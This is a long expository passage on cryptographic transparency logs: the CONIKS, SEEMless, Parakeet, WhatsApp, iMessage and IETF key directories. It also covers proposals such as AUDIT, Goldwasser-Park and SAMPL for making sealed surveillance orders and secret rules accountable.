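This version, which Melara and colleagues published in 2015, is flawed because the hash in step 1 leaves out v. A provider can choose any group element B in place of h^r, compute s and t, and then solve h^t·v^s = B for v. The proof passes although v is not h^k, and each choice of B gives another index for the same name, which determinism was supposed to prevent. Sharon Goldberg and Leonid Reyzin found a security error in the scheme, presumably this one, which Melara and colleagues had copied from an earlier paper and later corrected. The specification by Goldberg and colleagues includes v in the hash, so the provider has to choose v before it knows s.

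A VRF hides a name only from people who do not have its proof, because anyone with the proof can test guesses against it offline until one verifies. A directory should therefore send the proof for "bob" only to people who asked for "bob".

### What users and auditors check

Bob's phone looks up Bob's name in every epoch and compares the returned key with the expected one. Melara and colleagues call this monitoring, and only Bob's devices monitor his key. Mary's phone could detect that Bob's key had changed, but not whether he had bought a new phone or an attacker had replaced his key.

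Auditors check that the provider shows everyone the same tree. They collect the signed roots, verify the signatures and confirm that each root contains the hash of the previous one. They see no names, keys or indices, so anyone can be an auditor. In CONIKS the providers audit each other, and a user's phone queries a few of them at random to find out which root they have received.

A provider could show Alice one root and Bob another, and split the auditors between the two versions. If a fraction f of the auditors has Alice's version, then k random checks all fail to warn her with probability f^k, and k checks by Bob all fail with probability (1 − f)^k. The provider does best with an even split, which gives it a (1/4)^k chance of going undetected. After five checks each, the chance that at least one of them detects the split is 99.9%. If half the auditors secretly help the provider, the chance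 is still about 94%.

*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft internet standard for such directories, describes a way to do this without auditors. A user asks for the current root over an anonymous connection and compares it with the one received while logged in. If the provider is showing different users different versions, it can't tell which one to send to an anonymous user, so it will probably send the wrong one sooner or later.

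CONIKS auditors do not check whether the changes inside the tree are legitimate. A provider could insert a false key for Bob at two o'clock and restore the real one at three, and the roots would still form a valid chain. Bob's phone therefore has to check every epoch, including those it missed while switched off. Stanford's lecture slides, *Key Transparency*, list this as a limitation, since an offline user finds out about a false key only afterwards. Later designs reduce the checking that key owners must do.

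Melara and colleagues estimated the costs for a provider with about 4.3 billion users, hourly epochs and 1% of users changing keys each day.

| Task | Download | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one contact | About 1.2 kB | 33 hashes, an index proof and a signature |
| Monitoring one's own key for a day | About 17.6 kB | 24 signatures and the hashes that changed |
| Auditing one provider for a day | About 2.5 kB | 24 signed roots |

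These figures assume compact elliptic-curve signatures. With RSA signatures, monitoring would take 22.6 kB a day. The prototype server took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million users, which is easily fast enough for hourly updates.

### What the directory still reveals

Anyone allowed to use the directory can look up one name at a time, and the proof of presence or absence shows whether that name is registered. Melara and colleagues aimed only to match the privacy of email servers, where it is possible to test an address but hard to list them all. The provider can require a login and limit the number of queries. If it identifies users by phone number and allows each account 100 lookups a day, someone with 1,000 accounts would need about 27 years to test a billion numbers. But the limit doesn't protect someone whose number the attacker already has, because one query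 is enough. McMillion's draft also allows a service to answer only for people whom the user has accepted as friends.

A user can also choose a stricter setting, in which the directory stores the key in encrypted form and only chosen contacts can decrypt it. Strangers can still check that the entry is consistent, and anyone who can query the directory can find out whether the user exists.

The length of a proof reveals the approximate number of users. A tree with a million entries is about 20 levels deep, and one with four billion is about 32. The provider can add dummy entries that look like real ones, so that outsiders learn only an upper limit. Doubling the apparent number of users this way adds one hash to each proof. Dummy entries don't weaken the directory's security, because nobody looks them up and a lookup for Bob still leads to only one place.

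Proofs also reveal when a neighbour's key changes. In the small tree, every proof for Alice's key includes the hash of Bob's leaf. If that hash changes, Bob has probably changed his key, and Alice knows the leaf is his if she has looked him up. Chase and colleagues call this a tracing attack. They point out that people mostly change keys when they get a new device or discover a break-in, and that a person who rarely changes keys is a more attractive target. Alice could usually get the same information by looking Bob up every day. The leak matters most if Bob has blocked her, because the provider still has to send her proofs about her own key.

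Rate limits and dummy entries do not fix this. The provider could use a new k_n in each epoch, which would change every hash in the tree. But if Alice has already looked Bob up, she has his commitment and can recompute his leaf to see whether it still matches, so the provider would have to replace the salts too. Melara and colleagues suggest periodically reshuffling all the indices, which means rebuilding the whole tree. Chase and colleagues instead add each new key as a separate entry with its own index, so outsiders learn only how many keys changed. Their design developed into SEEMless, a forerunner of the directories that WhatsApp and others now run.

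None of these measures hides anything from the provider, which also sees who looks up whom. Melara and colleagues suggest that users could hide their lookups by sending queries through other providers.

### Every entry has an owner

Bob's phone can check his directory entry because it created the key and so knows what the entry should contain. McMillion defines the owner of an entry as a user who either initiates all changes to it or must be informed of all of them. A companion draft, *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), gives owners a monitoring procedure separate from the one for their contacts. When every entry has an owner, no outsider needs to read the whole directory.

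If a provider signs two different roots for the same epoch, the pair is proof of misconduct that anyone can verify. An owner who finds a false key may not be able to convince anyone else, because by default the provider can replace a key without a signature from the old one, so that people who lose their phones can keep their usernames. If Bob says he never asked for the change and the provider says he did, outsiders cannot tell who is lying. Users can choose a strict policy under which every change needs the old key's signature, but a user who then loses the key also loses the username. Melara and colleagues assume that the provider cannot block all of a user's communications, since the user has to be able to raise the alarm.

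An authority could apply some of this to confidential approvals by listing them under public labels, such as one for each type of DNA synthesiser, and using a VRF to give each label a single position. Everyone who asked about a label would get the same commitment, and a proof of absence would show that the authority had approved nothing under that label. But the authority could still file a questionable approval under a label that nobody thought to ask about.

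A secret safety specification has no independent owner who could do what Bob's phone does. By McMillion's definition, its owner would be the authority, which is the party outsiders want to check. The people it is meant to protect don't know what it should say. Even someone with a chip that enforced it could at most confirm that the chip had loaded the text behind the log entry, not that the text was right.

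## WhatsApp and iMessage: key directories checked by outsiders who cannot read them

CONIKS left most of the checking to users' phones, because its auditors saw only the signed roots and not the changes inside the tree. WhatsApp and Apple both launched key directories in 2023. WhatsApp made its tree append-only so that outsiders can check every change without reading any entry. Apple stayed closer to CONIKS and left more of the checking to users' devices.

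### SEEMless: keeping every version of every key

SEEMless, a system that grew out of work by Chase and colleagues, never changes or removes an entry. When Alice replaces her key, the server adds an entry for "alice, version 2" at a new position and leaves version 1 where it was. Auditors can then check that each new tree contains everything in the last one, plus some additions. A false key therefore stays in the tree, where Alice's phone can find it when it is next online.

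Keeping the old keys makes it harder to know which one is current. A dishonest server could send Bob a stolen key that Alice has already replaced, or invent a version that she never requested. Chase and colleagues' design therefore keeps two append-only sets. The "all" set holds every version of every key, and the "old" set holds only the replaced versions. The "all" set also gets a marker each time a user's version number reaches a power of two.

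Suppose Alice is on version 5. Bob's phone accepts her key if the server proves that:

- "alice, version 5" is in "all";
- Alice's marker for 4, the largest power of two up to 5, is in "all";
- "alice, version 5" is not in "old".

Alice's phone makes the matching checks, confirming that version 4 is in "old", that versions 6 and 7 don't exist, and that there is no marker for 8 or any higher power of two. If the server had given Bob a false version 9, his phone would have required the marker for 8, and Alice's phone would find that marker. The number of epochs limits how high the version number can go, so after a million epochs Alice's phone needs about 20 proofs. Under CONIKS, it would have had to check every epoch.

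Chase and colleagues also state that the data published for each epoch reveal only how many keys the server added or replaced and how many users' version numbers reached a power of two. They prove this by showing that someone who knew only these two numbers could produce fake roots and proofs that nobody could tell from the real ones. A log of confidential approvals could come with a similar statement of what it reveals, so that the authority and the public would both know this in advance.

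The guarantee requires at least one honest auditor for every epoch, though not necessarily the same one each time. If nobody audited epoch 500, the provider could have removed a false key in that epoch, and audits of all the other epochs would still succeed.

### Parakeet: storing the history for billions of users

SEEMless needed too much storage for a service as large as WhatsApp. Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues estimated in *Parakeet* that WhatsApp's two billion users would create or replace about 10 million keys a day, and that SEEMless would need about 27 terabytes to store the first year. It uses so much space because it saves a new copy of every tree node that changes, so that the server can reproduce the tree as it was in any past epoch.

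Parakeet instead records in each leaf the epoch when the server added it. The server keeps one tree and can reconstruct an earlier version by ignoring leaves added later. In tests, the directory for 5 million users took about 4.5 gigabytes, and Malvai and colleagues expected about 850 gigabytes for a billion.

Even this tree grows forever, so they also designed a way to delete old entries, which was difficult to do safely. Suppose Alice replaced version 10 of her key years ago. If the server could delete any old entry, it might delete the one that marks version 10 as replaced and keep version 10. It could then "prove" to Bob that version 10 is current.

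Their solution deletes old entries in two stages. The server first overwrites them with a fixed value, called a tombstone, and then deletes them in a later epoch. Auditors check that the server puts tombstones only on entries older than a certain age and deletes only entries that have one. Alice's phone has to come online between the two stages to confirm that the server is deleting only versions she has replaced. If her phone stays offline throughout, she loses this guarantee for that period.

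Malvai and colleagues also proposed a group of outside witnesses who sign each root. With four witnesses, of whom one may be dishonest, a root needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, at least one of whom is honest and will not sign two different roots for the same epoch. In general, the system needs 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures to tolerate f dishonest witnesses.

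### One WhatsApp epoch

WhatsApp's open-source Auditable Key Directory links each phone number to the public key of the account's main phone. It combines ideas from SEEMless and Parakeet. WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023) describes what happens in an epoch.

1. Someone installs WhatsApp on a new phone, which creates a key pair and uploads the public key. The server stores the key and puts a copy in a queue.
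2. Every five minutes, a program empties the queue. It works out a position for each change by applying a verifiable random function to the phone number, the version number and a flag that marks the key as current or replaced.
3. The program puts a hash of each change at its position and recalculates the tree up to a new root. The root and the next number in sequence define the epoch.
4. It creates an append-only proof that connects the previous root to the new one, and uploads the proof to public storage at Amazon. A setting there blocks changes and deletions for five years.
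5. It signs the root with a private key that only this program can use.

The small CONIKS tree shows how an append-only proof works. In that tree, the root was the hash of P and Q, and P was the hash of an empty node at 00 and a node R, which covered Alice and Bob. Suppose Dave registers and his entry belongs at 001. The proof consists of R, Q, the empty node and the hash of Dave's entry. The auditor calculates the root with the empty node and compares it with the previous epoch's root. The auditor then replaces the empty node with the hash of Dave's entry, recalculates the root and compares it with the new one. If both match, nothing under R or Q has changed. The auditor sees none of the existing entries and only the hash of Dave's. WhatsApp's tree leaves out empty nodes, but the principle is the same.

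An ordinary user can check a contact's key by opening the contact's information or encryption page. The phone then requests two proofs, one for the contact's key and one for its own. It recalculates the root from each proof and checks WhatsApp's signature on that root with a public key built into the app. The screen shows success, a recent change still in the queue, or a failure. After a failure, the two users should compare a 60-digit number or scan each other's code, as they could before the directory existed. Checking every pair of people in a group of 100 by hand would take 4,950 comparisons, and more each time somebody changed phones.

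In August 2023, phones could not yet request the full history of their own keys, though WhatsApp intended to add this feature. Without it, a phone checks only its latest key, so it could miss a false key that WhatsApp had added and then replaced with the real one, two changes that the full history would show.

### What Cloudflare checks and signs

WhatsApp's signature on a root shows that the root came from WhatsApp, but WhatsApp could still sign two different roots for the same epoch and show them to different people. In 2024 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began auditing the directory as an outside party. Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that the auditor has to establish that each epoch is unique and valid.

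Uniqueness is the quicker check. For each epoch, WhatsApp sends Cloudflare a line containing the epoch's number, the previous root and the new root. Cloudflare's software checks that the number is the next in sequence and that the root is new, then adds the time and signs. It should refuse to sign a second, different root for the same epoch, so a provider trying to show two versions of the directory would have Cloudflare's signature on only one.

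To check validity, the software downloads the epoch's proof from WhatsApp's public storage, keeps a copy and repeats the calculation described above for all the changes at once. If an old entry has disappeared or changed, the roots will not match, and the epoch fails. This check takes much longer, so it runs separately. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Cloudflare and WhatsApp engineers Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, explains that the two checks produce two signatures with different keys. The first signature arrives promptly but does not show whether the tree is sound, and the second comes later.

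Cloudflare receives no names, phone numbers or public keys. According to McMillion, an auditor in this position can still learn how many changes happened, in what order and roughly when. The auditor can't tell whether a change represents a new user, an existing user with a new phone, or a dummy entry that the operator added to hide how fast the service is growing.

Anyone can repeat the audit with Plexi, a free command-line tool from Cloudflare. The user enters the auditor's address and the log's name, and Plexi fetches an epoch, checks Cloudflare's signature and recalculates the proof. In Meunier and Galicer's published example, Plexi reported "success" for both the signature and the proof of epoch 489,193, which Cloudflare had signed on 23 September 2024. People who don't trust Cloudflare can download the same proofs from WhatsApp's storage and check them with the open-source code.

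Users also need to know that the root their phone received is the one Cloudflare signed. Meunier and Galicer offer a website and the command-line tool for checking whether Cloudflare's signature matches WhatsApp's. Both help only people who choose to check, and most users of a messaging app will not.

### Scale, and an incident

By the time of the 2025 talk by Galicer and colleagues, WhatsApp was publishing an epoch every 30 seconds (2,880 a day) instead of every five minutes. Shorter epochs contain fewer changes and are quicker to check, but they give the systems on both sides less time to recover from a fault. The table combines published figures with estimates derived from them.

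| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 2 billion | Malvai and colleagues |
| Epoch length | 30 seconds | Galicer and colleagues |
| Changes per epoch | About 3,500 | 10 million changes a day, spread evenly |
| Proof size per epoch | Roughly 7 megabytes | A formula for the number of tree nodes, at 32 bytes each |
| Time to check 1,024 changes | 69 milliseconds | A test of Parakeet on a cheap cloud server |

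The estimate of 10 million changes is probably high, since it assumes three devices per user and WhatsApp's 2023 directory recorded only the main phone. The formula for proof size comes from *OPTIKS* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2024) and doesn't account for neighbouring changes sharing part of their proofs. An auditor would have to download up to about 20 gigabytes a day, which a company could do easily but would be a lot for a volunteer.

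Galicer and colleagues also describe an incident in which the directory stopped publishing epochs. New keys piled up in the queue, and the proofs grew to six times their normal size, more than Cloudflare had planned for. Checking slowed, and Cloudflare resumed signing only after the engineers fixed the problem. In the talk, they described no sign of tampering and reported that neither the directory nor the auditor had been corrupted so far.

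If its directory is corrupted, WhatsApp plans to restore a backup, or restart from the last good state or from nothing, agree on a new log name with the auditor, and release a new version of the app. A restart breaks the chain of proofs, so it would give a dishonest operator an ideal chance to remove an inconvenient entry. McMillion recommends that after a move to a new log, every owner check that their entry arrived intact and all users receive the old log's final root. A log of confidential approvals would need a similar rule, with somebody other than the authority keeping the old commitments.

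Few organizations besides Cloudflare audit key directories. Galicer and colleagues suggest this is because few people understand what the directories guarantee, each service uses a different design, and auditing billions of entries takes a lot of computing power. A log of safety specifications would avoid the last problem. An authority might approve only a few specifications a week, so a university or a newspaper could check the log on an old laptop.

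### iMessage: devices that check the log themselves

Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* introduced Contact Key Verification, an optional feature that warns users when the key directory may have given them a false key. Apple's directory service still sends Alice's phone the keys for Bob's devices. A second service, called the transparency service, keeps a public commitment to the same information, and Alice's phone checks the keys it received against that commitment.

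The transparency service uses a log-backed map, a searchable tree like the one in CONIKS with an append-only log that records its history. To find a person's position in the map, the service applies a verifiable random function to their phone number or email address and hashes the output with SHA-256. Changes normally enter the map within minutes. Until then, the service issues a signed promise to add the change, so a new device can send and receive messages immediately. The Messages app checks that the service has added the change within 48 hours.

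Apple added a signing key for each account. One of the user's devices creates the key and shares it with the others through iCloud Keychain, an encrypted store that Apple says it cannot read. Every device signs its own messaging key with the account key. So if an attacker broke into the directory service and added a device to Bob's account, that device's key would lack a valid signature unless the attacker also replaced the account key.

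Each of Alice's devices also periodically looks up her list of devices in the directory, checks the result against the transparency service, and compares it with a list that her devices keep in encrypted storage. The stored list also records whether she has turned the feature on, presumably so that an attacker cannot suppress warnings by making it appear that she has turned it off. If anything differs, Alice gets a notification. She sees a warning in her conversation with Bob about a problem with his keys only if both of them have turned the feature on.

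WhatsApp relies on outside auditors to confirm that its directory only grows, while Apple's Messages app checks consistency proofs itself for the most important logs. To find out whether Apple is showing different people different versions of a log, the app adds the log's current hash to the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages, where the server can't read or alter it. The receiving device then checks that the hash fits the log it knows. Malvai and colleagues doubted that such exchanges would work for billions of users, since phones are often offline and an attacker might isolate a particular person. Apple reduces the difficulty by using messages that people are sending anyway, but two groups who never write to each other could still see different logs.

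Apple acknowledged that devices would miss some inconsistencies that only a third-party auditor could detect. It still launched the feature with an internal auditing service, citing the size of its log, and said it planned to share details of its public auditing strategy in 2024. The log was receiving more than two billion entries a week, while the largest certificate logs had taken about four years to collect that many.

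iMessage users who want more certainty can compare short codes, for example over the phone. Alice's device then stores a hash of Bob's account key and warns her if that key changes. The check still holds when Bob buys a new phone, because the new phone gets the same account key. In WhatsApp, users have to compare codes again after every change of main phone. A well-known person, such as a journalist, can also publish an iMessage code that strangers can add to their contacts before the first message.

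### What outsiders can audit and what they have to trust

| | WhatsApp | iMessage |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that the record only grows? | Cloudflare, and anyone who downloads the public proofs | Users' devices for the main logs, and Apple's internal service at launch |
| What would reveal two versions of the record? | Cloudflare signs one root per epoch | Devices exchange log hashes inside messages |
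| Who checks that a key is right? | The owner's phone, when the owner opens a contact's page (as of 2023) | The owner's devices, periodically, if the owner has turned the feature on |
| What do outsiders have to trust? | Cloudflare not to help WhatsApp show two versions | Apple's own audit of whatever the devices cannot check |

In both systems, users also have to trust the app. The company that runs the directory writes the software that checks it, and a dishonest version could display "verified" even when the proofs failed. Cloudflare and WhatsApp addressed part of this in 2022 with a browser extension called Code Verify. It hashes the code of WhatsApp's web version as the browser runs it and compares that hash with one that Cloudflare holds. Matching hashes show that everyone is running the code that WhatsApp committed to, but someone would still have to read the code to know whether it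 does what it should.

A chip that enforces a confidential specification would raise the same problem, since its owner would have to trust the manufacturer's claim that the chip checks the log.

### The IETF standard and other services

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on key directories since 2023. Its drafts include an architecture by McMillion and a protocol by McMillion and Linker. In 2026, IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, the group's list of documents, showed that the group had reached consensus on the architecture. The protocol was still in progress as of its November 2026 draft, so the services running today follow their own designs.

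The protocol combines two trees, much as Apple's system does. A prefix tree holds a commitment to every version of every key, and a log records each new root of that tree along with the time. The operator can run the system alone, pay an outside auditor, or hand most of the work to an outside manager. An auditor sees only tree positions and commitments, which conceal the names and keys. A manager learns almost everything the operator knows, including all the names and keys and how often people look up a particular name.

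McMillion and Linker specify what an auditor must do before signing a change to the log:

1. Check that the time is no earlier than that of the last change.
2. Check that the lists of added, removed and moved entries are in order and contain no duplicates.
3. Check that each new entry goes to a position that was vacant, unless the same change also removes the old entry there.
4. Check that the entries to be removed or moved were really in the tree.
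5. Check that each removed entry had been in the tree for at least one of the log's regular checkpoints.
6. Calculate the old root and compare it with the one on file.
7. Calculate the new root.
8. Sign the new root.

The fifth step gives the owner a chance to see an entry before it disappears. It serves the same purpose as the tombstones in Parakeet but takes less work for everyone. Users receive the auditor's signature with each answer from the directory, and their phones reject an answer if the latest signature is too old.

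The scheme assumes that the operator and the auditor do not conspire. To make a conspiracy less likely, an operator can use several auditors and require signatures from a majority. With five auditors and a threshold of two, one pair could sign the true root and another pair a false one, whereas a threshold of three would require at least one auditor to sign both.

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, now has an outside auditor too. The security company Trail of Bits (2026) helps verify Signal's keys and takes no payment for it from Signal or anyone else. Signal's automatic check does not cover conversations that a user started by searching for someone's username. McMillion explains that if a service first converts a username into an internal account number, and nobody checks that conversion, the service can return the number of an account it controls. The directory will then provide a valid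 proof for the wrong account. Similarly, in a log of approvals, a chip could request "the current rule for DNA synthesisers" and receive the identifier of some other rule.

Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, also has a key directory, which according to Len and colleagues combines ideas from CONIKS, SEEMless and Parakeet. Their system, OPTIKS, simplifies these designs. To prove that version 5 of a key is current, the server shows that version 6 does not exist, which removes the need for the "old" set and halves the storage. A dishonest provider could assign a new key to someone who has left the service and stopped checking their keys, then impersonate them, so OPTIKS keeps a permanent list of closed accounts that phones consult. Its operators can delete records from earlier periods, usually months, to save space, but a user who did not check during a deleted period can never find out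 whether the directory held a false key for them then.

### A false key that passes the audit

Suppose a break-in or a secret order leads WhatsApp to add a false key for Bob to the directory as version 6 and mark version 5 as replaced. Cloudflare receives one root for the epoch, confirms that no old entry has changed, and signs. Plexi reports success to anyone who runs it. When Mary opens Bob's contact page, her phone also reports success, because the key it received is the one in the directory.

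All these results are correct, and they show that WhatsApp has kept one record and has not rewritten it. But the record contains a false key. McMillion and Linker acknowledge in their draft that an operator can still attach a new key to someone's account, and that the protocol ensures only that the owner can see it. Bob's phone has the real key, so it will detect the false one when it next checks his entry. Until then, whoever holds the false key can read what Mary writes to him.

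## Sealed surveillance orders and secret laws: proposals for accountable secrecy

The owner of an entry in a key directory can eventually find a false key, but nobody can check a secret surveillance order in this way. When a US judge orders an email provider to hand over a suspect's messages, the court often seals the order, which hides it from the public, and forbids the provider to tell the suspect. The secrecy is meant to keep suspects from finding out and changing their behaviour, but it also means that only the judge, the agency that asked for the order and the company that obeys it can read it.

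### Orders that courts forget to unseal

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which a law enforcement agency first asks a federal judge for an order. If the judge signs it, the agency presents it to the company, which hands over the data or contests the order. In 2016, US agencies sent Google 27,850 requests affecting 57,392 accounts and Microsoft 9,907 requests affecting 24,288 users. The public knows these numbers only because the companies chose to report them.

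Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who ruled on surveillance requests, described the effects of sealing in articles published in 2009 and 2012. A seal should be temporary, but courts forget many of the orders they have sealed. People who want to know whether a court approved surveillance of them must find out that a record exists, confirm that its seal has expired, and request it from the right courthouse.

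Hardly anyone appeals these orders, either. The target does not know about the order, the company saves money by cooperating, and an agency that loses before one judge may not want to risk a precedent that binds it everywhere. Smith wrote that judges issuing these orders had "literally no appellate guidance".

He proposed that every sealed order have a public cover sheet giving the kind of data, the suspected crime, the length of the seal and the reasons for it. Outsiders could then count the orders and ask for each one when its seal expired. Courts could do this on paper, but outsiders would have no proof that the sheet matches the order, or that the order a court releases years later is the one the judge signed. Frankle and colleagues also point out that a careful criminal could watch the cover sheets for signs of an investigation.

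### One order under AUDIT

Frankle and colleagues designed AUDIT, a system that adds cryptography to the cover sheet. They assume that judges follow the procedure but may forget to unseal orders, and that agencies and companies may cheat. They cite the case of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Suppose an agency investigating a fraud wants emails from the account heron@mailco.example. Judge Ruiz approves the request on 1 March and seals it until 1 October.

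1. Judge Ruiz posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. She may add facts from the cover sheet. She also posts a commitment to the email address alone, and writes the salts into the sealed order so that the agency can use them.
2. The agency commits to the address in its own request, using a new salt. It posts this commitment with a zero-knowledge proof that the address is the one the judge approved, and sends the request and salt to the company, Mailco.
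3. Mailco checks the judge's signature on the order and compares the request with the agency's commitment on the ledger. If they match, it posts a commitment to the emails it is about to hand over, with a proof that they fit the order and the request. Then it sends the emails to the agency.
4. On 1 October, anyone reading the ledger can see that the seal has expired and ask for the order. If the judge opens the commitment, people can check the order against the entry from March.

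The judge may also refuse to unseal the order, perhaps because the investigation is still running. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* explains that the public then learns of the refusal. Without the ledger, the public cannot tell whether a judge is deliberately keeping an order sealed or the court has forgotten it, because it cannot see the order in either case.

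While the seal is in force, an outsider can also pick an entry and ask the agency to prove that the request behind it obeyed a rule the outsider chooses. If the agency refuses, a judge decides whether it must comply, and the public receives that decision.

A forged order would be much harder to use under this system. The forger would need a commitment on the ledger signed with a judge's key, and the judge could notice an entry she had not made.

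### What each proof reveals

The agency's proof in step 2 points to a particular entry by Judge Ruiz, so readers can see which judge approved the request and when. In a district with few investigations, that might be enough to warn a criminal group. Frankle and colleagues therefore built three kinds of proof that reveal different amounts of information.

| What the agency proves | What readers learn | Size of the key for checking | Time to check |
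|---|---|---|---|
| "I can open this commitment" | An action took place, and the agency has the record | 10.6 kB | A few milliseconds |
| "The address in my request is the one in this order" | Which order the agency relied on | 20.8 kB | A few milliseconds |
| "The address in my request is in one of these 100 to 1,000 orders" | Some order in the group covers the address | 1.0 to 10.2 MB | 40 to 338 milliseconds |

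Each proof is 287 bytes. The agency needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create one, and about a gigabyte of storage for the keys used to make all three kinds. Checking the proofs takes little enough computing that volunteers could do it. If all of Google's 27,850 requests in 2016 had produced two proofs each, one from the agency and one from Google, a single computer could have checked them in a little over five hours, even at 338 milliseconds per proof.

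Because the group proof hides which order each request relies on, readers cannot notice an agency using one order for ten requests. Timing can still reveal the order, since a request posted ten minutes after the only order of the day probably relies on it. An agency could avoid this by posting its entries in weekly batches.

The proofs in the table compare only the committed text, such as an email address, so they don't show whether the agency asked for March's emails or ten years' worth. Frankle and colleagues note that the same tools can prove other relations, such as "less than", which would allow a proof that the requested dates lie within the approved ones.

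Someone must also set up the system honestly. Creating the keys for each kind of proof requires random numbers, and anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that institutions such as the Supreme Court and the Administrative Office of the US Courts generate the keys together, ideally with other branches of government. The setup is safe if at least one participant is honest and destroys its numbers. These participants all belong to the government, so people who distrust it as a whole might also want a university or a civil liberties group to take part.

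### Joint statistics without pooled records

AUDIT also lets the courts publish totals without showing one another their records. It uses secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from private numbers without revealing them. Here is a small example with two judges and three appeal courts, in which all sums keep only the last three digits.

Judge Ruiz issued 7 orders against Google, and Judge Kim issued 5. Ruiz picks 412 and 903 at random, then chooses 692 so that the three numbers add up to 2007, which ends in 007. She sends one number to each of three appeal courts. Kim does the same with 250, 118 and 637, which add up to 1005. Each appeal court adds the two numbers it received and keeps the last three digits, which gives 662, 21 and 329. These add up to 1012, and the last three digits give the total number of orders, 12. Even two appeal courts working together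 could not work out how many orders either judge issued.

In the real design, twelve appeal courts add up the judges' figures, which stay secret as long as at least one court is honest. Each judge only sends twelve messages and can then go offline. When Frankle and colleagues made all the judges take part in the whole calculation, a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. With the twelve courts, it took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, which is more than the roughly 900 federal judges.

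Questions such as "How many courts issued more than ten orders to Google?" take longer to answer, because the courts must compare hidden numbers instead of only adding them. The twelve-court version handled nearly 250 judges in about the time that the simpler version needed for 35. Large runs took tens of minutes, which is acceptable for a report published once or twice a year. All the tests used random numbers on a single computer, so they left out the delays of a real network.

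Statistics can leak secrets if courts publish them too often. If the total for a small district rises from 3 to 4 in the week that the police question a suspect's friend, the suspect can guess why. The totals are also accurate only if judges enter the right numbers. Outsiders can partly check this, since the total number of orders should equal the number of judges' order commitments on the ledger.

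### Records checked against a secret rule

In AUDIT, the law is public and only the orders are secret. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, journalists and scholars have complained that some US law is classified. The best-known example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance for national security, meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. Ordinary regulators may also have reasons to hide rules. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) observe in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that disclosing a regulator's algorithmic tools may make them easy to evade.

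Goldwasser and Park (2017) proposed a way to show that secret records obey a secret rule. Suppose the rule says that an agency may demand a suspect's decryption key only if the suspect is on a certain list and two named officials have signed. An official writes the rule as a program that answers "permitted" or "not permitted", and posts a commitment to it. Each time the agency demands a key, it posts a commitment to the record of that demand. It then proves a statement of this form:

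"I know a rule R, a record r and two salts s and t such that H(s ‖ R) is the committed rule, H(t ‖ r) is the committed record, and R permits r."

Readers of such a ledger would learn how many demands the agency had logged, that each one obeyed the rule, and whether the same rule applied to all of them. If the authority rewrote the rule the day before an unusual demand, readers would see a new commitment to a rule on that date. They would not learn what the rule said or who the suspect and officials were.

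The method suits rules that a computer can apply. If a rule requires "reasonable suspicion," a person has to decide whether the suspicion is reasonable, and the program can only check that somebody signed a statement saying it was.

Goldwasser and Park claim that nobody can backdate a record in their scheme and that its proofs are short. They also claim what they call accountable deletion, which presumably means that an agency cannot quietly discard a record. In one variant, an agency pays a fee that depends on the contents of its record, such as a fee for breaking a regulation, while the contents stay private. They designed the scheme to run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, whereas the courts could run AUDIT's ledger.

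They also claim that secrecy holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A Pedersen commitment offers this, unlike an ordinary salted hash. To commit to a number m, the authority picks a random r and publishes g^m·h^r, where g and h are fixed public values. For every possible m, some r would give the same result, so an attacker can't work out m from the published value alone. This matters for a permanent ledger because an attacker may still be studying today's entries in 50 years.

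However, binding depends on a calculation being too hard for the authority to do. An authority that could find the power to which g must be raised to give h could open the commitment to a different number. A large quantum computer could find that power, so an authority might one day be able to misreport what it committed to under a very long seal.

Two members of a cryptography mailing list were unimpressed by the paper. Carboni (2018), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a thread named after the paper, objected that people already store encrypted WikiLeaks files for free, so there is no need to pay for storage. But a blockchain also fixes the date and order of the entries, which volunteers' copies do not. His other objection, that the government removes the names of the companies involved when it releases secret decisions, seems stronger. A redacted document will not match a hash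 of the full text, so outsiders could not check it against the ledger.

An authority can let readers check a redacted document by committing to each paragraph separately, with its own salt, and putting the resulting hashes in a Merkle tree. When it releases the document, it publishes the hash of each redacted paragraph in place of the text. Readers can then confirm that the visible paragraphs are original and count the redacted ones.

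Gutmann (2018), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, was more dismissive, suggesting that researchers with a neat idea invent a problem for it to solve. That is unfair, at least to AUDIT, because Judge Smith had complained about sealed orders years before any of these papers appeared.

### SAMPL: checking the data as it changes hands

Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues argue in *SAMPL* that AUDIT relies too much on agencies and companies to record their own actions. They add an independent body, the Enforcer, which relays every request and reply between the agency and the company. The Enforcer checks them against the judge's order without learning the suspect's name or reading the emails.

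Each user has a real identity, a nickname and a series of temporary pseudonyms, linked by proofs. The judge's order gives the Enforcer the nickname and the permitted dates. It also contains the real name, encrypted so that only the judge, agency and company can read it. The company stores encrypted emails in batches, and the user signs the root of a Merkle tree covering each batch.

When the company replies to a request, the Enforcer checks that each email falls within the permitted dates and belongs to a batch signed by the right user. The company gives the agency the decryption key only after the reply passes. If an agency asks for too much or a company sends too much, the Enforcer blocks the transfer and identifies who was responsible. After repeated failures, it can name the offender on the ledger.

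In tests, the cryptographic checks on a reply covering 30 users and 50 days took just under ten seconds, which is fast enough to be practical. But email users would need software that signs every batch, and the Enforcer has to be honest. Panwar and colleagues suggest giving this role to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which already audits the FBI after the fact. Sceptics may not regard it as independent, because it belongs to the same department as the FBI.

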